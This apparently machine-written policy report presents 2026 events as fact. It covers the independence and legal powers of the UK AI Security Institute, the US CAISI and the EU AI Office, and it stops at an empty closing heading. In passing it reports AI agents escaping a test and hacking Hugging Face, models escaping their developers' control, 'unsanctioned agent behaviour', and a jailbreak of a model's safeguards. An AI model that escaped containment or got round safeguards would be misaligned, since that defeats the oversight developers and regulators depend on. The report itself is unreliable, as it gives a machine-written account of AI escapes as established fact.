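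Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the British institute had seen both models before release. That early access did not prevent an American order from later cutting off foreign users. In July a South Korean official told MLex that Washington's growing influence over releases had caused unease among the world's leading AI safety institutes. In August CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

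On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners. This was the first time it had not let UK AISI test one of its models before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before.

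British officials were more worried in private. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of a Financial Times report, says they feared the institute would stop receiving the most advanced models. Some suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the new model, though they had no confirmation. In August, the Cabinet Office had reportedly already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access.

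Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the matter at Prime Minister's Questions. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it might also help to reduce them, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. De Zoete's letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, confirmed Anthropic's decision. Kelly (2026) quotes from the letter in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

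The dispute widened on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies review new models first. Both companies had released new models two days earlier. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The institute had recently tested Astra, but the official's claim may still be true, because the American agencies could have finished reviewing Astra first.

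A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard, while others played down the request's effect. The timing was awkward for Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations in New York presenting Britain as an "honest broker" between countries on AI and arguing that the institute should have a leading role in AI safety.

Access returned on about 11 October, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. According to The Indian Express, Narayan attributed the government's confidence that it could test the newest models to "the conversations we've had". The only model he named was Gemini 4 Argon, made by Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. His statement therefore did not show that the institute had obtained either the models it had missed or Mythos 5.1.

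### What could a British law have changed?

Legal independence from British ministers would not have changed Washington's request, but it might have brought a clearer account of what was happening. A director whom ministers couldn't dismiss could have announced the loss of access without waiting for a committee to ask. Such a director might also have been less able to end the dispute. Talks between governments settled it, and Burnham and Narayan had a strong reason to press for a body that belonged to them to regain access.

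The value of a legal power to compel access depends on why a model is unavailable for testing. If a company sells a model in Britain but prefers not to have it tested, a British regulator with this power could fine the company or stop the sale, and most companies would probably cooperate rather than lose customers.

The power would be weaker against a request from the White House. The request reported in September was apparently not an order, so a company under a British legal duty could have told Washington that it had no choice. This might have worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, which want British customers. But they also depend on the American government for contracts and permission to sell abroad, and Washington had shown in June that it could turn a request into an order.

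A British legal power to demand models would be nearly useless against an order like the one in June. British testers are foreign nationals, so Anthropic would have broken American law by obeying a British demand. A fine would punish the company for a conflict between two governments, and the testers still wouldn't get the model.

Britain also had no sales of Mythos 5.1 to stop, because Anthropic did not at first offer the model to any organisation outside the United States. A law could instead apply to any company that sells some product in Britain, and cover even the models that the company does not offer there. The government would then have to threaten to block ordinary AI products that British people use, and ministers might be reluctant to carry out that threat over a model that is not available in Britain. Britain has more leverage over Google, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters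 in London, although the parent company is American.

The practical case for an access power is therefore strongest where companies, rather than foreign governments, block access. The power would also establish in advance what testers are entitled to see, which each company now decides for itself.

### Voluntary testing and the risk of capture

The Ada Lovelace Institute has criticised voluntary testing since at least 2024. It argues that companies that can refuse a test can also set its terms, such as how long the testers have and how much of the system they see. It has called for legal powers to back up the testing. The disputes of 2026 make its objection look stronger, though such powers would only partly solve the problem of Washington's part in those disputes.

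The government has said that the institute is for research and that other bodies should regulate. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems where people use them. Asked in the Lords that October about giving the institute binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave a similar answer and stressed its commitment to "rigorous, scientific research".

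This division of labour has some advantages. Engineers may talk more freely to testers who can't fine them, and a regulator would have to spend time on procedures and appeals. But a medical or financial regulator can deal only with how its own sector uses a model. It has no obvious way to examine a general-purpose model before release, as the institute does. Ritchie points out that Labour's own 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

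MPs returned to the question after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

Capture is a separate worry, but voluntary access makes it more likely, because a tester that will need a company's permission again has a reason to be lenient. The government also has other interests in the same companies. On the day Kyle renamed the institute, he announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised both projects in the government's press release.

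People have also moved from government to Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to the company. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the job, and noted that he had met the company once, at a round table. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Neither man was running the institute when he joined Anthropic, but the institute's staff can see what jobs may be open to them later.

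By contrast, Hogarth sold his early investment in Anthropic after joining the institute. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion when the New York Times interviewed him, so selling may have cost him a fortune. The sale removed his most direct conflict of interest, but it was his own choice, so we can learn little from it about the rules for everyone else.

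The institute's published work is the best evidence against capture. It has reported ways to bypass the safeguards of companies it depends on, and shortly before the Mythos 5.1 dispute it published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. Anthropic then withheld the next version from the institute. Retaliation is unlikely, because every other organisation outside the United States was excluded too. But Anthropic declined to comment, and because their agreement was voluntary, it didn't have to give a reason.

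## Why was the American centre sidelined, and would a law have protected it?

In 2026 the White House took over decisions about the most powerful AI models, and no law required it to consult CAISI or to let the centre publish. A statute could have given CAISI fixed duties and required it to publish its results. It would have done less to protect the director's job, because the Supreme Court has been giving presidents more freedom to dismiss officials. It also could not have made the president's advisers agree with the centre.

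### A new mission in 2025

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, removed the word "safety" from the centre's name. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", but the centre had never had the power to limit anyone.

The new list of tasks departed less from the centre's earlier work than the speech did. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and help resist foreign rules that the administration considered excessive.

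The change went further than Britain's renaming four months earlier because it gave the testers a second aim, American competitiveness, which an unwelcome test result could harm. Lutnick didn't need a vote in Congress to make the change.

### Two directors in four months

The White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director in April 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials acted once they realised where he had worked. Anthropic was then suing the Pentagon over the use of its models in autonomous weapons, and some officials thought this feud led to his dismissal.

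Dismissing Burns within days looks more like a political objection than a response to a conflict of interest, although the accounts of the motive are second-hand. There can be good reasons to keep a company's former employee from testing its models, but a government with that concern would normally ask Burns to stay out of decisions about Anthropic, or rule him out before hiring him.

His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during President Trump's first term and had no obvious tie to Anthropic. He resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure, but the administration did not explain it, according to NDTV. His resignation is poor evidence of interference, because he may have left over the White House's growing control or for a private reason.

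Arvind Raman, who already ran CAISI's parent institute, took over as acting director and still held both jobs in November. An acting director who also runs a larger organisation has less time to argue for the centre.

### The order to stop publishing

The clearest interference came in June 2026. Administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt was meant to last while the government implemented a new executive order on AI, which asked developers to submit models for voluntary review.

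The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The White House did not deny their account. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

Officials had also made CAISI delete an announcement in May that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. The Journal's sources said the White House wanted the announcement removed while it finished the executive order. Deleting the announcement did not itself cancel the agreements behind it, and CAISI went on testing models internally.

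It isn't clear how much the June order covered. The centre has published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but NDTV gives no dates for them. The order could have been a complete stop if both came out before June, but officials must have made exceptions if either came out later. An exception for Chinese models would be worrying even if every published result were correct, because readers would learn about the faults of foreign models without being able to compare them with American ones.

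The stop was supposed to be temporary, but it lasted. Congress started asking about it in August, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The chemistry test that the centre made with Scale AI became public, but it is a set of questions and doesn't show what government testers found in any particular model.

The administration had a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because a detailed report on how to make a model attack computer networks could help an attacker. This would justify leaving out the method, or delaying a report until the developer had fixed the fault, but not withholding every assessment. The British institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview within a week.

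### Who decided to block Mythos and Fable?

The June order against Anthropic's newest models gave CAISI its best chance to influence a major decision. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. By Friday evening the Commerce Department had issued its order and both models were offline.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House on the Thursday that users could get around Fable's safeguards, according to three unnamed officials cited in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the administration had asked for Amazon's opinion. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others on Friday morning. Officials spent about a day trying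 to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model before they used export controls, which are legal limits on sending technology abroad.

CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, but it played only a marginal part in the decision. Transformer describes a "war of influence" among people with access to the president. They included Bessent, Wiles, several business leaders and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Lutnick was apparently less influential than the others. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, when the models were already offline.

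Sacks gave the administration's reasons in public. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that he wrote that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to remove a model's safeguards. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed it as a minor risk and refused to fix it. According to Sacks, the administration then acted reluctantly, and its earlier quarrels with Anthropic had nothing to do with the decision. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and said its response had damaged the government's trust.

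Semafor also reported a different motive, citing one unnamed person who said the White House suspected a group linked to China of having used Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company. Both statements could be true if officials chose not to tell Anthropic what they suspected.

Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was, calling it "narrow" and arguing that it should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). The company also said other models already on sale posed the same risks. At least one security researcher who had seen the underlying work said it was defensive research, not a jailbreak.

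### How much did CAISI's tests count?

A testing centre could have helped settle much of that dispute. Its staff could have used Amazon's method on Fable and several rival models, then compared how much each helped an attacker. If the rivals helped just as much, withdrawing Fable alone would have done little for security. If only Fable gave dangerous help, the government's case would have been much stronger.

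According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline. The centre has not published its findings, and Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence. That is probably right, given who attended the meetings and how quickly they acted. But officials may have read the results and found support in them for a decision already under way, or the testers may not have examined Amazon's method.

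The government also reversed the decision through negotiation. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, according to Transformer. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted American organisations to use Mythos again. He wrote in his letter that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). When he lifted the remaining controls four days later, he said that Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. CAISI's staff may have checked the safeguards, since they were the obvious people to ask, but the public can't tell whether they did or whether they agreed with him.

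The administration also delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with little involvement from CAISI. The British institute seems to have been doing more useful testing. In their reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, developers credited its testers with finding several vulnerabilities and listed none from CAISI. This comparison is slightly unfair, because CAISI's findings may have gone to the government without appearing in a company's report.

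### From Gold Eagle to the Super Intelligence Force

New federal projects gave the centre no publicly visible role. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, which coordinates reports of security flaws across government. The list of participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI, although testing AI for cyber risks is one of the centre's main jobs. CAISI's staff could still take part through their department, so its absence from the list is weaker evidence of sidelining than the order to stop publishing. Shortly before that order, the White House had published a national-security memo whose section on AI threats also left out the centre.

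On 3 August the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). CAISI was reportedly going to play a "crucial" role in it, but that role is hard to verify and easy to change while the only document describing it is secret.

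President Trump ordered the government on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This explains the centre's latest name change. The order applies to official communications and documents other than statutes, so it could rename the centre, which had no statute of its own.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to him and to Wiles. As Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists them, its leaders are:

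- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who is in charge
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office

None of them comes from CAISI or the rest of the Commerce Department. The Force has 120 days to recommend what the government should do, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Its work covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches, and overlaps heavily with the centre's. The deadline falls in early 2027, although the president can extend the Force's work or move it elsewhere.

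Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael showed that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter that needs secrecy. In the same AP report, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testers would still have if companies also hired their own evaluators, as the companies had promised to do in a White House accord in September.

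The centre still existed at the end of November. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, had raised its 2026 funding to about $15 million. Its staff included some of the best AI specialists in Washington, such as Paul Christiano, who formerly led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

### Why did the White House push the centre aside?

The feud with Anthropic explains Burns's removal fairly well but little else. The deleted announcement concerned three other companies, and the White House stopped publication under a director with no known connection to Anthropic.

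Rivalry within the government explains more. Cairncross and Bessent wanted security officials to have a larger say in testing, and the executive order was a victory for them. The Journal's sources said some officials were angry with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In the later projects too, intelligence, defence and White House officials gained responsibilities while the civilian testers lost visibility.

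Concern for the industry's growth played a smaller part. Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models, but his warning applied to testing by any agency. OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more money and responsibilities. The company may have valued CAISI's expertise, and it also had good reason to prefer civilian testers who could not stop a release over security officials who might delay one.

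OpenAI's support was not enough to protect CAISI, probably because the centre lacked the varied allies that had shielded the departments Carpenter studied. Its most visible supporters were AI companies, policy specialists and a few members of Congress. Few voters had heard of the centre, let alone relied on it, so officials could silence it without upsetting many people.

The centre's small budget made all this easier but probably did not cause it. CAISI had enough staff to test Fable before the government blocked it. The people making the decision apparently didn't think they needed the results.

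### Can Congress protect an official from the president?

The leading American case on removal protection began after President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the FTC in 1933 over a policy disagreement. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died a few months later, and his executor sued for the pay he had lost.

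The Supreme Court ruled in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because the constitution gives the president the executive power. But in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) it unanimously allowed Congress to protect members of the FTC from dismissal. The commission investigated and reported for Congress and judged cases much as a court does, so the justices did not regard its work as purely executive. Congress later gave members of the NTSB the same protection.

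The Court narrowed this rule in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), ruling that Congress could not protect the single director of a powerful consumer regulator from being dismissed at will. The majority recognised two exceptions to the president's power to dismiss officials. One covers groups of experts without substantial executive power, and the other covers junior officers with limited duties and no authority over policy or administration.

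### The dismissals since 2025

President Trump began testing what remained of the rule within days of returning to office. The table lists the best-known cases from his first year.

| Month in 2025 | Body | Whom the president dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| January | National Labor Relations Board | Gwynne Wilcox |
| January | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Three Democratic members |
| February | Merit Systems Protection Board | Cathy Harris |
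| March | FTC | Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya |
| May | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Three Democratic members |
| May | NTSB | Alvin Brown |
| June | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Christopher Hanson |
| August | Federal Reserve Board | Lisa Cook, who stayed in office while she sued |

The administration did not accuse most of these officials of misconduct. It told Slaughter, for example, that her service was inconsistent with its priorities. But Trump did accuse Cook of mortgage fraud, which she denied.

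In May 2025 the Supreme Court let the dismissals of Wilcox and Harris take effect while their lawsuits continued. The Court said in *Trump v. Wilcox* that this did not put the Federal Reserve at risk, because the Fed is a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the country's first national banks. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the Fed's independence rests on the same legal foundation as other agencies'. She has a point, but the Court had a practical reason to reassure financial markets. An AI safety body could hardly claim the same exception, since it has neither the Fed's structure nor its history.

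Lower courts had ordered the government to reinstate Slaughter because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same agency and the same law. On 22 September 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the president keep her out of office, and it agreed to hear her case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. It asked the two sides to argue whether it should overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, and whether courts can prevent a removal from public office at all.

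At the hearing on 8 December 2025, the government argued that today's FTC does executive work, suing companies and making rules, so its members must answer to the elected president. Slaughter's lawyers replied that Congress had been creating independent commissions since the 1880s, and presidents had signed those laws. Most of the conservative justices seemed to favour the government, though Brett Kavanaugh wanted to protect the Fed's independence. *Humphrey's Executor* had not been overruled at that point, but it was already failing to keep these officials in their jobs.

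### Would the rule have covered CAISI's director?

The final ruling in Slaughter's case matters a great deal for the FTC but less for CAISI. Slaughter helped lead an agency that sues companies, while CAISI's director runs a small unit inside a department and cannot order a company to do anything. The Court has long treated such junior officials differently. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), it allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of a naval officer whom the head of a department had appointed. The Court left that decision in place in *Myers*.

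Even if presidents may freely dismiss anyone who leads an agency with executive power, which is their strongest position, Congress could argue that CAISI's director does not lead such an agency, because the centre only tests models and reports on them. That argument might fail because the director also manages staff and a budget. *Seila Law* lets Congress protect some officers from dismissal, but not those with administrative authority. Congress might find it easier to protect a chief scientist who only approved test reports, since that role would fit the exception better.

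Giving CAISI the power to demand models or delay their release would make it harder for companies to ignore, but under American law it would also strengthen the president's claim to control whoever used that power. The legal case for protecting the centre's staff is stronger if the centre lacks such powers. Britain does not face this trade-off, because its Parliament can give a regulator both strong powers and a protected head.

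Even a valid rule against dismissal might not have kept Burns in his job. If courts can't reinstate a dismissed official, a director who wins a lawsuit may receive only lost pay, as Humphrey's estate did. The White House would also have checked Burns's background more carefully if it could not easily dismiss him, and would probably have chosen somebody else. Ennser-Jedenastik's finding about party appointments in Europe is consistent with this.

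More importantly, a ban on dismissal would not have dealt with most of what happened to CAISI. Officials told the centre to stop publishing, made it delete an announcement and took decisions without it, and did not have to dismiss anyone to do so. A protected director could have resisted the first two more safely, but would still have been absent when Bessent and Wiles discussed Fable.

### What could a statute still secure?

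If Congress created CAISI in law, as bills introduced in 2026 would do, a commerce secretary could not abolish it with an announcement, but the protection would be incomplete. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews government surveillance programmes, is a useful comparison because it also investigates and reports but cannot give orders. The board continued to exist under an unchanged law after the dismissals of January 2025, but they left it with one member, too few to do most of its official work.

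The NTSB lost a member in 2025 but still finished its investigation of the Reagan airport collision. It had enough members left to vote, a large professional staff and a legal duty to report. One dismissal does less damage to a body like that than to a small centre that depends on its director.

A statute can also authorise funding for the centre, but that does not guarantee the centre will receive it. A law that authorises $20 million lets Congress provide up to that much, but Congress must still do so in a separate spending law. The administration may then refuse to spend it. In August 2025 it moved to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the financial year that the money would expire before Congress had to act. The Supreme Court let it withhold most of that sum while a lawsuit continued.

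Legal duties would probably have helped CAISI more. If a law had made the centre responsible for testing advanced models, the White House could still have set up a rival group, but it could not lawfully have told CAISI to stop. Congress could also have required the commerce secretary to obtain a written assessment from the centre before restricting a model on safety grounds. That requirement would have forced officials in June 2026 to find out whether Amazon's method worked on rival models too. The law would need an emergency exception allowing the secretary to act at once and obtain the assessment within, say, a week. The secretary could still block a model despite the assessment, but the evidence would be on file.

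A duty to publish would have addressed the June order most directly, because officials would have been telling the centre to break the law. But such duties work slowly when a president resists them, and they don't guarantee the staff to do the work. A 1990 law requires the government to produce an assessment of climate change every four years. When George W. Bush's administration missed a deadline, environmental groups sued, and in 2007 a judge ordered it to produce the report by the following year. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the several hundred scientists writing the next assessment and took the website with the earlier ones offline.

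The executive branch also claims a right to review what its staff tell Congress. A 2007 law required the privacy officer of the Department of Homeland Security to report to Congress without changes or comments from superiors. The next year, the Justice Department advised that the law could not stop the president from reviewing the reports. A president who accepted that advice could delay or soften an assessment by CAISI even if a statute forbade it.

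Secrecy would be even harder to deal with, because officials can classify a finding about cyberattacks or biological weapons, sometimes for good reason. Congress could require CAISI to publish a short version that named the model, the type of danger and whether the safeguards had held, without explaining how to defeat them. CAISI could send the full version to the congressional committees that already handle secrets. Officials who wanted to suppress a result would then have to persuade people outside the administration that even the short version was too dangerous to publish.

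## Do strong legal powers make up for weak separation from government?

Strong legal powers can help a body get information that companies would rather withhold, but they can't make its political leaders act on it. The EU AI Office can demand documents and models from AI companies, which neither UK AISI nor CAISI can do. It is also part of the European Commission, whose leaders handle trade disputes with the United States and promote European AI companies. In its first four months with full powers, the Office sent companies several rounds of questions, but the Commission announced no fine and no restriction on any model.

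### An office inside the Commission

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission, which created it by its own decision in January 2024. It belongs to DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. The AI Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, so the Act's references to the Office are legally references to the Commission. The Office's director is Lucilla Sioli, according to Agence Europe. The Commission appoints its own directors and can move them to other posts, and nothing in the Act protects the Office's director from this.

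The Office investigates, but decisions formally belong to the Commission's college of 27 commissioners, one from each member state, who can delegate routine ones. The commissioner responsible for AI is Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy.

Unlike national ministers, European commissioners are barred by the EU's treaties from taking instructions from any government, and the European Parliament can remove them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. This gives the AI Office some protection from national governments, but none from the Commission's own leaders.

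### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's powers cover general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Their providers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

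Enforcement normally starts with a request for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the company has to provide, set a deadline, and warn of fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. If the answer is inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model, and the Act lets it demand access to it through a programming interface or to its source code.

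The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The company can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make those binding.

Fines for these providers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion. The maximum fine for ignoring a request or obstructing an evaluation is the same as for breaking the safety rules, so a company can't reduce the possible penalty by hiding evidence. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can cancel or change any fine.

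### The first requests

Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent its first requests in late August 2026 to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training material and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

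Other accounts mix the two sets. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq's division is more specific and probably correct. If so, far fewer companies had to answer the safety questions. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

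OpenAI and Anthropic drew the most attention because their models had hacked outside organisations during tests that summer. Both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes a Euronews report that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission also wanted to know whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

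A company can be fined for giving the AI Office an incomplete answer, whereas giving one to UK AISI would risk some goodwill. But the Commission has not published the answers or its opinion of them. In November, campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, were still urging EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

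Four months is not long for a case of this kind. The Commission took about two years to fine the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission was also still building secure facilities for testing advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The Commission may also lack the power to punish the summer's hacking incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption covers the incidents. Virkkunen maintains that the rules apply throughout a model's life. The exemption would be harder to claim for a model that was already on the market when it escaped, so the Commission needs to know which models were involved. A more independent AI Office would face the same legal doubt.

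### What counts as interference?

The AI Act requires some independence of the national authorities that enforce parts of it, but not of the AI Office. Under Article 70, the national authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The article does not fix how long their heads serve or who can dismiss them.

EU law sets much stricter independence requirements for data protection authorities. They must act with "complete independence" and may not seek or take instructions from anybody. Their members serve for at least four years, and governments can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify for the job. Each authority chooses its own staff and has a separate budget. Provisions like these raise a regulator's score on Gilardi's index. The AI Act applies the same standard to the authorities that oversee high-risk AI used by police, border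 agencies and courts, but EU legislators chose not to apply it more widely.

The meaning of "complete independence" comes from a court case the Commission brought against Germany. German state governments supervised the authorities that checked how companies handled personal data, and the Commission argued that this broke a 1995 EU law.

Germany replied that the authorities needed to be independent only of the companies they checked. It argued that state supervision was just the administration making sure its own officials followed the law. The European Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Commission v Germany* (2010). It held that "complete" independence rules out direct and indirect influence from the state as well as from companies, and that supervision allowed a government to influence or even replace an authority's decisions.

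The judges also explained why a government might want to interfere. It could be a business partner of the company, or want to use the company's databases to collect taxes or catch criminals. It might also favour a company that was important to the local economy.

The Court held that the "mere risk" of political influence was enough, even without proof that any government had interfered. One reason was "prior compliance", in which an authority decides cases the way it thinks its supervisors want. The other was that its decisions had to be above any suspicion of bias. The "mere risk" test avoids the need to prove interference that nobody recorded. EDPS (2010), a statement by the EU's data protection supervisor, summed up the ruling as meaning that an authority must not be part of the government.

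In 2012 the Court ruled against Austria, where the members of the data protection authority were free from instructions but its office was part of the federal chancellery. The chancellery supervised the official who managed the authority's daily work, and the chancellor could demand information about all of that work. In 2014 the Court ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection commissioner's six-year term early, even though the government had done so by replacing his office with a new authority.

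Germany objected to this independence on democratic grounds, arguing that officials who can give orders to citizens and companies should answer to a minister, who answers to parliament. The Court replied that a parliament can still appoint an authority's leaders, define its powers and require reports, while courts check that it obeys the law. SCL's *The Independence Illusion* disagreed, arguing that somebody must be able to step in when a regulator behaves irrationally or disproportionately. Courts can do some of this, but they are slow and may not help when a regulator does too little.

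More than a year after the Commission won the case, it still had to send Germany a formal request to comply, according to the privacy blogger Dissent (2011) in *European Commission requests Germany to ensure independence of data supervisory authority*.

The AI Office would fail the test that the Commission persuaded the Court to apply to Germany. It works inside the administration that supervises it, and its political leaders have interests in the companies' success or failure. This arrangement is legal because the test applies only where EU law requires complete independence. But the Court's concerns about the German states also apply to the Commission.

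### An alert that the Commission can ignore

The AI Act gives independent scientists a formal way to warn the AI Office. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most work at universities, and all serve in a personal capacity for two years. They must be independent of AI providers, but they are less independent of the Commission, which picks them and can renew their terms.

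Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that the Act's stricter rules for the most capable models should apply to it. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to. The Act also doesn't require it to answer the panel in public, whereas the American transportation secretary must publicly answer the NTSB. Ignoring an alert could still embarrass the Commission if the danger turned out to be real and outsiders knew about the alert.

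The panel's first visible influence came through ordinary consultation. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Virkkunen about models that had escaped their developers' control. Its members then contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies to list every case of a model escaping containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed.

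This combination is useful because, although the experts can't compel a company to do anything, a company that ignores their questions risks a fine once the AI Office has put them in a formal request. Unlike UK AISI, the experts also don't depend on the companies for access. The weakness is that the Commission decides which questions to send and what to do with the answers.

### Trade threats and industrial policy

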